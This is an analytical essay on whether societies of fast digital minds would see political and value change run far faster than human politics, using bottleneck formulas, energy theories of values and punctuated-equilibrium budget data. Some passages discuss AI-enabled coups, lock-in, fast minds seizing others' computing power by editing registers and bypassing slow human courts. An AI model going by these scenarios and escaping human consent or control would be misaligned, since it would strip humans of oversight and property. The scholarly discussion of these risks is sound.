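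Hanson's surprising result holds despite most of this doubt. If the economy doubled every seven months, a doubling would take about 600 subjective years at s = 1,000, and the fast minds' world would seem to them nearly as static as the medieval world seemed to farmers. Their economy would seem to change faster than ours only if it doubled in less than five and a half days.

### Required steps and independent channels

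Several factors can set the pace at once, and the result depends on how they combine. For example, a land reform might take humans ten years, with nine years of debate, drafting and lawsuits and one year of surveying the fields, both of which are necessary. At s = 1,000, the first nine years shrink to just over three days, but the surveying still takes a year. The whole reform is then about 9.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinkers could not make it more than ten times as fast.

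This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking as the part of the job that speeds up. If p is the share of the original time that goes on physical steps, the new time is p + (1 − p)/s of the old, and

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Now consider a country that has had ten changes of government in a century. Nine followed lost wars or failed harvests, and one came purely from a quarrel inside the ruling party. Here each cause can bring down a government without the others. At s = 1,000, the wars and harvests still account for nine changes a century, if they keep to calendar time, but the quarrels now account for a thousand. The total rises from ten to 1,009, or about a hundredfold. If q is the share of changes that thinking can produce alone,

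speed-up = q × s + (1 − q)

Times add up in the first case, so the slowest part dominates, while rates add up in the second, so the fastest part dominates. The next table applies both formulas at s = 1,000. In the middle column, the physical share is the share of time that physical steps take. In the last column, it is the share of changes that have physical causes.

| Physical share | Speed-up if every change needs both steps | Speed-up if either cause is enough |
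|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 990 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 900 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 500 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 101 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 11 |

Two people who agree that half of political change is physical could still disagree by a factor of 250 about how much fast minds would speed it up. For a country that now has one upheaval a century, the 90% row implies an upheaval either every 90 years or every year.

A formula that Hanson uses to join eras of growth covers both cases. It combines two rates, x and y, as

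(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the rates add, as they do for independent causes. When a = −1, the formula gives the rate for two steps in sequence, which is Amdahl's law. As a falls towards minus infinity, the combined rate approaches the slower of the two, as it would if both steps ran in parallel and the change had to wait for the later one. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the shift from hunting to farming, which means farming largely replaced hunting and did not have to wait for it. A similar estimate for politics would settle much of the dispute, but it would require records of societies in which thinking and physical processes ran at different relative speeds.

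### Which political changes have a slow step

Some changes need a physical step. For example, taking a mine from its human owners requires someone to get control of the site. But if the humans own shares in the mine, a court of fast minds could cancel their entry in the register after ten subjective minutes of deliberation, which is 0.6 seconds of calendar time. In Hanson's scenario, much of the wealth that humans would live on would presumably be shares or similar claims.

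War might also involve fewer slow steps. Hanson expects most em war to be cyber war, because physical travel feels painfully slow at em speeds. He also thinks that shifting coalitions of em clans (groups of copies of the same person) could dominate the politics of firms and cities. Coalitions form and break up through talk, so it seems that coalition politics among neighbours could move at close to the full speed of em minds.

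Formal rules can slow political change by requiring fixed delays. Sweden's parliament can normally amend the constitution only by voting twice for the same text, with a general election in between. A constitution for fast minds could require ten calendar years between the votes, and thinking faster would not shorten the wait. The rule would bind only those who respected the constitution, so a coup could still bring change sooner.

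Slow steps can also disappear. Hanson argues in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that fields of innovation which depend only moderately on physical processes can compensate by spending more money. The land reformers could likewise hire more surveyors or use satellite images, which would raise the cap of ten. In IEEE Spectrum he predicts that organisations will put fast minds in key positions and that slow human committees and regulators will become marginal. A required human signature might become a formality by the second year.

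A route to upheaval that looks independent may still contain a slow step. Party quarrels, for example, often start over a lost war, a budget shortfall or a new industry that has made one faction rich. If such causes multiply only as fast as the economy grows, a thousand subjective years of politics could use them up, and the rate of quarrels would fall back towards the rate of economic doublings. This is probably the best argument for expecting politics to slow down relative to thought. However, it would have to hold for nearly every route, because one that accounts for only 1% of upheavals today would raise the total rate of upheaval elevenfold if it ran at the full speed of thought.

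## Physical experiments, hardware and energy as limits

If most party quarrels start over a new industry or a budget shortfall, somebody has to build the industry or spend the money before the quarrel can begin. Sceptics can turn this into a general argument against fast political change:

1. Much political and value change follows material and technological change.
2. Material and technological change needs experiments, construction and energy.
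3. Faster thinking does not speed these up.
4. So the politics and values of fast minds would change much more slowly than the minds think.

The strength of the conclusion depends on what share of political change waits for material change, and on how much fast minds could speed up material change. They could surely speed it up at least a little.

### Morris on energy and values

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris makes the boldest case for the first premise in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, where he argues that energy drives long-term change in values. In his account, each way of getting energy (foraging, farming and burning fossil fuels) lets only certain kinds of society succeed. According to Pitetti's (2017) summary, foragers prefer equality to hierarchy and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence, while people in fossil-fuel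 societies want equality and tolerate very little violence.

Energy affects values indirectly, by changing which choices work best. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) explains that a mobile band cannot pile up possessions, and that its members can leave if a would-be chief pushes them around. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, Morris says that farming societies needed roads, ports and irrigation, and that those with top-down organisation outcompeted the others. Farms rarely produced enough surplus to attract free workers with wages, so landowners used force, and Aristotle called slavery natural. Industrial societies did better with other choices, such as letting women take jobs and Jews own property. Societies that chose badly lost ground to their neighbours or copied them.

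On this theory, the arrival of digital minds would itself upset values. A worker who runs on electricity and whom an employer can copy is probably as big a change as the plough. Values would then settle until the next such change. But Morris doesn't expect material change to be slow. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he says his index of social development has risen by about 900 points since the ice age and would reach about 5,000 within a century if current rates of increase continued. He thinks that would transform what it means to be human. So his theory supports the sceptics' first premise but not their third.

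Critics have found many societies that don't fit Morris's theory. Ranalli points to herding peoples, who had their own warlike values and forced their rule on farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and elsewhere. He also denies that farming made slavery necessary, since many farming societies did without it. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice had fairly modern values long before coal came into wide use. Morris treats them as exceptions that drew extra energy from trade, but Ranalli thinks commerce itself encouraged free thinking and social mobility, however much energy it brought in. He adds that the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment came before industry and helped bring it about.

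Pitetti reports that Morris defends his broad categories by saying that all scholarship simplifies and the question is how much simplification a problem requires. That is a fair defence for a theory about ten thousand years, but such broad categories are much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a pension will last, because values can vary enormously within one energy system. Morris notes that Athens and Sparta were both farming societies with very different political and gender relations, and that liberal democracy and Nazism were rival ways of running an industrial economy. Germany relied on the same coal in 1932 and 1938, but its law protected a Jewish shopkeeper's property only in 1932.

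People also disagree about how energy changes values. In the first interview, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that fossil fuels made people rich enough to spend time learning and arguing about right and wrong. Morris replied that this could well be true, but he puts more weight on competition. He regards the two explanations as versions of the same theory because more energy is the ultimate cause in both.

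Coal may have changed values by giving people time to think, or through competition between economies. Morris says that historians can't yet tell which. The difference may not matter much for human history, but it is crucial for fast minds. If the change came from time to think, minds at s = 1,000 would have that time without any new power stations. If it came from competition, they would have to wait to see which economies won.

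### Value changes that needed little new technology

The campaign against the British slave trade is a good test of the first premise, because the campaigners used old tools. A committee formed in London in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The campaigners relied on pamphlets, petitions, public meetings and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Printing was already more than three centuries old. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the economic decline of the West Indian sugar colonies had prepared the way for the ban. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted against it. If Drescher is right, a major change in values went against Britain's material interests.

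Iran changed faster. Within weeks of the revolution of February 1979, the new rulers suspended a law that had given women wider rights to divorce. The economy depended on oil both before and after the revolution. Revolutionaries spread Ayatollah Khomeini's sermons on cassette tapes, but tapes were cheap and common by 1979, and digital minds could exchange sermons without building anything.

Other changes did need new things. Attitudes to sex and women's careers would probably not have changed as they did in the 1960s and 1970s without the contraceptive pill. The premise holds for some changes and fails for others, and nobody has a good estimate of the proportions. Norms about work and family seem to depend more on material life than laws or the outcomes of power struggles do.

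### Why the world looks slow and noisy to a fast mind

Much of government works like a thermostat. It measures something, compares the result with a target and adjusts a policy. In *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2018), a paper on the effects of faster computing, Anders Sandberg points out that the outside world becomes sluggish and noisy to a very fast controller. The controller takes readings so often that almost nothing changes between them, and most of the difference between two readings is measurement error.

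Suppose a job scheme raises employment by 1% a year, and a survey of employment is typically off by 1%. A human government that waits a year will see an effect about as large as the error. A government at s = 1,000 that waits one subjective year has waited 8.8 hours, and the effect is a thousandth of the error. It can average many surveys, but the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of surveys. To see the effect as clearly as the human government does, it needs

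number of surveys = (e / (g × t))²

where e is the error of one survey, g the effect per calendar year and t the waiting time in calendar years. With e and g both at 1% and t at a thousandth of a year, the answer is a million independent surveys in 8.8 hours. Better instruments would help, but no instrument can measure an effect that has not happened yet.

This is good evidence for the second and third premises as they apply to policies that work through the physical world. But politics could still change before the results of those policies arrived. A monthly employment report would reach these minds once every 83 subjective years, and they could argue and vote in the meantime. Human voters sometimes abandon an ideology because its policies have visibly failed. A fast society could adopt and drop several farm policies before the first harvest, with no evidence about any of them. Slow feedback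 would therefore remove one cause of political change and one check on bad ideas.

### Mathematics, medicine and data centres in 2026

In 2026, AI made much faster progress on problems that could be solved by thinking alone than on those that required waiting for physical processes. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that OpenAI had released manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The same month, Axiom Math (October 2026), in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, announced that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification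 of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

Drug development has a similar thinking stage, followed by a slow one. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, puts the number of drug-like molecules at around 10^60, far too many to test, and argues that AI is currently most useful for searching such a space for promising designs. One bottleneck in medicine is testing those designs on patients. Insilico Medicine (September 2026), in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, announced the start of the last major stage of trials for a lung drug that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. Designers running at s = 1,000 would experience that wait as 3,000 to 4,000 years.

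Digital minds also need data centres to run in. The International Energy Agency says that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centres, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). These constraints limit how many minds can run and how fast, but they would not slow the politics of minds already running.

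However, not every limit on AI research is physical. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Both kinds of task are done on computers, so slow laboratories or power lines can't explain the gap. It probably reflects what the agents are good at, and such limits can change quickly, since the overall figure was 23% in March.

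Like mathematics, work on values might depend less on physical experiments than medicine does. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of AI on growth, said he normally expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and coding but more than science and technology, because science and technology depend on experiments. If he is right, arguments about how to live would advance faster than the material changes that are supposed to drive them. But a new argument changes a society's values only if people accept it, and whether they accept it is harder to check than a proof.

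### What weak links show

Economists have a theory of why huge gains in one activity may do little for the whole economy. It starts from William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while those with slow growth become a larger part. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this to AI and concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

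Such activities are called weak links, after the weakest link in a chain. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that if people in 1970 had been told how cheap computing would become, few would have predicted that the US economy would keep growing at 2% a year.

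Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into a model. They assume that it is hard to make up for too little of one task by doing more of another. Their equations imply that if thinking tasks account for a share c of costs and become s times as productive, while nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

((1 − c) + c × s^a)^(1/a)

This is the formula Hanson uses to join eras of growth, with weights added. The exponent a comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another: a = (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 0.5, a is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti use a stricter value, σ = 0.3. The table uses their example, in which a third of the economy consists of thinking tasks that AI could do.

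| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | a | Output if thinking is 1,000 times as productive | Output if thinking is infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.2 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 2.9 times as high | 3.4 times as high |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times as high | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth, and speeding up thinking beyond s = 1,000 adds almost nothing. Coey (2026) says in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that this is largely why economists forecast modest effects from AI and AI researchers forecast enormous ones.

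The figure of a fifth is lower than it needs to be, because the calculation leaves the people who used to do the thinking tasks idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by nearly 80%, which is still far less than a factor of 1,000.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, and the results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The measurements behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how many tasks firms had automated. If the true rate of automation was half as high,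 their estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers each year falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

More importantly for digital minds, the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that need a human being, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient at night. An em with a good robot body could do at least the rewiring. We can therefore learn little from the model about a society in which nearly all workers are digital, except that it might avoid these weak links altogether. Such a society would still face steps that take time whoever performs them, such as waiting for a drug to work or concrete to harden. The third premise depends on steps of this kind, which the model does not measure.

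Weak links can also make politics less stable. In 1986, one failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though thousands of other parts worked. Charles Jones warns that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, they may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can do enormous damage. A government needs its army, treasury and communications all at once, so a rebel who disables any one of them may bring it down. Even if fast minds would be slow to build a new society, they could still wreck an existing one quickly.

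### How much faster material change could go

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, as cells and animals do.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change get in the way.
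- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects intelligent systems to find ways around most of these limits over time, except the physical laws. He forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) formalizes this way of thinking in a model where AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

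William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI research effort is growing hundreds of times as fast as human research effort, and that the combined effort will rise sharply once AI effort matches the human total. They think this could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even if new ideas get harder to find and experiments stay slow. On Morris's theory, a century of technological progress would presumably bring about a century's worth of value change. That would be a great upheaval for humans, but a hundred times slower than the proportional claim predicts at s = 1,000.

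Both forecasts assume that researchers can get around slow experiments. One way is to simulate them. Oettl notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, replaced years of laboratory work with seconds of computing. But its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and few fields have comparable data.

Researchers can also run experiments in parallel. A thousand clinical trials at once would test a thousand drugs in the time it takes to test one, which helps a great deal if one of them works. Running trials in parallel does not shorten any single trial, however, and it does not help if each trial depends on the results of the last.

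Choosing better experiments saves time in both cases. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt at each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The experiments all ran on computers, so the result may not carry over to laboratories. The savings are also limited, because a researcher who doesn't already know the answer must run at least one experiment.

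Finally, robots could build more robots, which would relieve shortages of factories, power stations and chips. This would multiply the number of building sites, but each site would still face physical limits. Moving a steel beam the same distance in a thousandth of the time takes a million times as much kinetic energy. A robot crew could work day and night without waiting for instructions, which might make construction several times as fast, but far less than a thousand times.

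Together, these replies show that the third premise is false as stated. Faster thinking would speed up material change, and a tenfold speedup seems plausible where experiments matter. A weaker form of the premise still stands, because none of the replies supports a speedup close to s = 1,000.

Some writers think the slowest part lies elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people and organisations will do more to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* likewise argues that new ideas will continue to face barriers to implementation. These arguments may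 well describe the next few years best. They would apply much less to a society whose firms and ministries consisted of fast minds, because reorganising those institutions would speed up as much as thinking did.

### Caplan and Hanson on bottlenecks to growth

Hanson forecasts in *The Age of Em* that the world economy would double every month, a much bolder claim than a tenfold speed-up. Caplan called it the craziest claim in the book. He argued on Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent such growth, including shortages of natural resources and good locations, and that zoning rules alone could prevent it.

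Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay both eras, but people eventually overcame them. He also asked whether such obstacles would hold if clearing them might quickly let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if ems arrived.

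Caplan's answer is a strong objection to the historical comparison. Twelve doublings in a year would multiply output by 4,096, so the supply of any material without a substitute would have to grow about 4,000-fold in that year. People had thousands of years to remove the obstacles to farming. But Caplan seems far too confident in putting the odds at one in a million, since growth has already sped up more than fiftyfold twice.

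Each monthly doubling gives digital minds 83 subjective years, which is plenty of time to rewrite a zoning code but does not increase the amount of copper in the ground. Caplan's physical bottlenecks therefore look much stronger than his political ones. A sceptic cannot safely use the political ones, because it would be circular to argue both that growth will be slow because politics is slow and that politics will be slow because it has to wait for growth.

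### Politics conducted in software

Both quantities fit into the earlier formula for independent causes. If q is again the share of political changes that thinking can produce alone, and the rest follow material change that runs m times as fast as today, then

speed-up = q × s + (1 − q) × m

The table uses s = 1,000 and three values of m. A speed-up of 1.25 corresponds to growth rising from 2% to 2.5% a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower case. The speed-up of 10 is MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, and 180 follows from Hanson's monthly doubling.

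| Share of political change that thinking alone can produce | m = 1.25 | m = 10 | m = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 10 | 180 |
| 1% | 11 | 20 | 188 |
| 10% | 101 | 109 | 262 |

In the bottom row, politics would run at least a hundred times as fast as ours whoever is right about economic growth. The sceptics' argument holds only if q is very close to zero.

Human history makes this doubtful, at least for ideology and law. In 325, the Council of Nicaea declared that Christ was of one substance with God the Father, and bishops and emperors fought over the wording until another council settled the matter in 381. The dispute sent bishops into exile and divided the Roman Empire's church, but taking part in it required no experiments. At s = 1,000, those 56 years would last 20 days. Lawyers can also change a country's rules through argument. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation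 in 1896 and rejected it in state schools in 1954, although the constitutional clause it was interpreting had not changed. War, migration and years of campaigning helped bring about that reversal, so a fast court might not repeat it in 21 days, though it could hear the arguments and issue the rulings in that time.

Factional politics might even get fiercer if hardware stayed scarce. A group of fast minds that wanted more computing power could get it sooner by taking someone else's share than by waiting for new data centres, because the transfer, as with the shares in the mine, would only require changing an entry in a register.

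## Shocks, rivals and slower partners

Human institutions rarely change as fast as they could. A parliament can rewrite a tax law in a few weeks, but most tax laws stay nearly the same for years and then change a great deal at once. If political change usually follows a shock, the politics of a society of fast minds might also change little until one occurs. The pace of political change would then depend on where the shocks come from.

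### Long quiet periods and sudden jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology, and explain it by a shortage of attention. A government faces thousands of problems and can deal seriously with only a few at a time. Pressure builds over the neglected ones until somebody has to act, and by then a small adjustment is no longer enough.

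Their main evidence comes from budgets. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) plots almost 4,000 yearly changes across about 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. Most lie between a cut of 5% and a rise of 15%, but far more are huge than a bell curve would produce, including rises of more than 150%.

Researchers measure this unevenness with L-kurtosis, a statistic that is about 0.12 for a bell curve and rises towards 1 as the data become a mix of many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, report 0.54 for total US federal spending and 0.43 for Danish central government spending. They compare politics to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds until they slip, even without a sudden push. In government, the friction comes from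 rules that make joint decisions hard to reach, so change should be more uneven where decisions are harder to reach.

The American figures only partly support that last prediction. Budgets are much more uneven than anything else the team measured, but new laws (0.25) are no more uneven than presidential election results (0.25) and slightly less uneven than New York Times coverage (0.28).

US spending from 1947 to 2014 changed just as unevenly during runs of at least four years in the same direction (0.58) as at other times (0.57), according to *How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024). The paper tested critics' objection that governments often move a budget steadily in one direction for years, which looks like sensible gradual adjustment. Almost 65% of yearly changes did belong to such runs, but the changes within them could be abrupt. Spending on housing assistance, for example,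 grew about 450-fold between 1954 and 1975, with nearly all of the increase coming in the last two years, when it jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion.

### The same pattern at a thousand times the speed

Punctuated equilibrium describes the shape of change and is compatible with almost any pace. If a fast society's problems multiply as quickly as its attention, it could have the same quiet periods and jumps as ours, compressed a thousandfold, as the proportional claim implies. If its problems come from outside at their usual rate, its government can give each one a thousand times as much attention. It could then adjust early and in small steps, and might have fewer jumps than ours even per calendar year. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) offers a faint hint of this. Brazil's budget changes became modestly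 less uneven after the country turned democratic, which the paper links to a democracy's better handling of information.

The earthquake comparison also allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a jump comes whenever pressure reaches a fixed level, that this takes T years in a human society, and that a share q of the pressure comes from the society's own disputes and inventions. If only that share speeds up, the earlier formula for independent causes gives

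time between jumps = T / (q × s + (1 − q))

If T is 50 years and half the pressure comes from inside, a society at s = 1,000 has a jump about every five weeks. If only 1% of the pressure comes from inside, it has one every four and a half years.

Other scholars put more weight on what people decide during a jump. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints on politics loosen. Powerful people then have more options, and their choices can shape institutions for a long time because later decisions build on them. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that some colleagues prefer models of gradual change.

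Fast minds would get through each critical juncture much sooner, even if faster thinking did not bring junctures more often. East Germany ceased to exist less than eleven months after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. For some of that time, a reformed but separate East German state still seemed possible. At s = 1,000, those eleven months would take less than eight hours. A human with property at stake could go to bed under the old order and wake up after others had built on all the important choices and made them irreversible.

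### Natural shocks and home-made ones

Earthquakes, solar storms and natural epidemics would not become more frequent in calendar time because digital minds ran faster. If a solar storm of a given strength comes once a century, it comes once every 100,000 subjective years at s = 1,000, which is 20 times the length of recorded history. The pathogens that cause natural epidemics can't infect digital minds, but they could kill the people who maintain the hardware.

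The political aftermath of a natural shock could still unfold at digital speed. In December 1972 an earthquake destroyed much of Managua, the capital of Nicaragua. The ruling Somoza family enriched itself from the relief money, lost much of its support among business owners and fell to a revolution in July 1979. At s = 1,000, those six and a half years would last less than two and a half days. A shock could also favour one group of minds over another. A solar storm in March 1989 left Quebec without electricity for about nine hours. In a city of digital minds, a similar blackout would stop all those without backup power, while those with it would live through about a subjective year.

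Other shocks arise inside a society, and some can already happen very quickly. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. In 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the machines it could attack within ten minutes. Factions and ideologies have so far developed only as fast as people can argue. Russia's Marxists split into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks at a congress in 1903, where they quarrelled over the wording of the party's membership rule. The congress lasted just over three weeks, but fast minds could hold it in about 35 minutes.

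Wars mix the two. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how stable societies with advanced AI could become. It argues that major wars and shifts of power result largely from social processes and technological progress, and that faster thinking would accelerate both. In 1914, the first declaration of war came 30 days after the murder in Sarajevo, which would be 43 minutes at s = 1,000. Armies would not speed up nearly as much. German planners expected Russia to need about six weeks to mobilise. Fast diplomats could negotiate for 115 subjective years in that time, so they might well settle the dispute before a conventional war started. They would not have that time before a war of cyberattacks.

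### Which shocks have caused most upheavals

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. Coups are conflicts among insiders, so most of these removals were of a kind that fast minds could produce quickly.

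But the figures show who removed a dictator, not why they acted when they did. Ethiopian officers deposed Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974, after a drought led to a famine that his government tried to hide. The drought would not have come sooner if the officers had thought faster.

*An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) finds that US federal spending from 1791 to 2010 grew along a few long exponential paths, and changed paths only at critical moments associated with wars or economic collapse. When war broke out in 1812, spending rose from $134 million to $332 million in a single year, in 2010 dollars. Smaller jumps don't need such a shock. Baumgartner points out that no war since 1947 has affected total spending in the same way, yet individual categories of spending have had as many jumps since then as the total had over the longer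 period. French budgets since 1820 are also almost as uneven without the years of war and occupation. *Policy Macropunctuations* (Jones, Baumgartner and True, 2002) traces some jumps to new ways of thinking about a problem and to groups that mobilise quickly.

Wars and economic collapses come largely from human decisions, so natural events alone seem to explain few of the big changes. Natural events are therefore unlikely to keep the politics of fast minds from speeding up.

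### Three lists of what brings regimes down

Technology might also remove many shocks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss this possibility because they are interested in lock-in, a state in which some values or power arrangements become very unlikely ever to change. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives his own list of what has made societies unstable. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his case for lock-in one of the less developed parts of his work. William MacAskill discusses similar ideas in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

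| Source of instability | Finnveden and colleagues | Karnofsky | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Technology could end it | Technology could end it | Technology could end it |
| Natural disasters | Backups and energy that doesn't depend on the sun make them survivable | Advanced technology reduces disruption to very low levels | Better forecasting makes almost all of them manageable |
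| New technology and the wish to improve things | Ends once people have invented everything important, or sooner if one coalition dominates | Fades as less remains to improve | Slows as fewer discoveries remain, then ends |
| Rebellion and loss of control | Loyal AI replaces human soldiers and officials | Governments can monitor and control far more | Leaders can prevent rebellion unless someone limits their power |
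| Rival societies | Ends if the world unites | May persist | Ends if one power dominates or defence becomes much easier than attack |

If technology removed every cause of upheaval, speed would stop mattering, because there would be no upheavals to accelerate. Finnveden and colleagues add that speed gives human rulers a motive to try, because they too would need a much more stable society to live out their own lives safely. But their essay is mainly about what a determined and dominant government could do, and they say little about how likely that is.

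Some items would also be much easier to remove than others, and natural disasters look easiest. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by darkening the sky and killing plants, and digital minds with nuclear power don't need crops. However, natural disasters would have happened at the same rate per calendar year anyway, however fast the minds ran. New technology would disrupt society more often until there was nothing left to invent, because inventions would arrive faster.

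The item on rebellion depends on what kind of digital minds a society has. An AI system that engineers have designed and tested for loyalty might never mutiny, but an em is a copy of a person, and people do mutiny. Loyal machines could even make a coup easier, including one led by a president. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI could suddenly replace many of the humans who have protected democracy by being unwilling to join a coup. He wants military AI that rejects illegal orders and resists illegal reprogramming.

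### Competition between societies

Karnofsky makes an exception for rival societies. Even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from abroad, or have to negotiate under the threat of one, and he sees no particular reason for technology to change that. Rivals can also weaken a government just by being more successful. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

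He gives three reasons why the competition might end anyway. Whoever first automates science could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries and take control of the world. The major powers might divide space among themselves and agree to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

The arithmetic in the first reason is correct, since three months at s = 1,000 contain 250 subjective years, but those are years of thought. The leader would still have to build its weapons, and a rival with old-fashioned nuclear missiles could destroy its data centres in half an hour. A treaty seems more promising, because rivals might be able to design AI systems together and give them the power to enforce it, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. The argument about defence matters little while everyone lives on Earth, where a cyberattack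 can reach any connected computer in a fraction of a second. MacAskill also notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

I therefore expect rivalry to outlast most of the other items, at least for the first decades of calendar time. Rivalry could also move nearly as fast as digital minds think, since spying, bargaining and cyberattacks all take place in software.

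### Waiting for human consent

If fast minds shared courts, markets and treaties with humans, as Hanson recommends, they would have to wait whenever a decision needed human consent. At s = 1,000, a ruling that takes a human court six months would take 500 subjective years for them.

Waiting slows change only if the fast side puts up with it. Suppose a fast population would set up its own court rather than wait more than 20 subjective years for a ruling. That is about a week of calendar time, so human judges would lose these litigants unless they could decide cases that quickly. A fast litigant could pause itself until the ruling and hardly notice the delay, but it would fall behind its competitors unless they all agreed to pause too.

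Humans also bypass slow partners. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Presidents often sign executive agreements instead, which need no such vote. These have made up more than 90% of the country's international agreements since the Second World War.

Poland-Lithuania had a veto that was harder to avoid. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had decided, and reform stalled for more than a century. In May 1791, reformers met while many of their opponents were still away for Easter, and passed a constitution that abolished the veto. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 neighbouring states had divided up the whole country. This fits the prediction of Baumgartner and colleagues that change is more uneven when decisions are harder to make.

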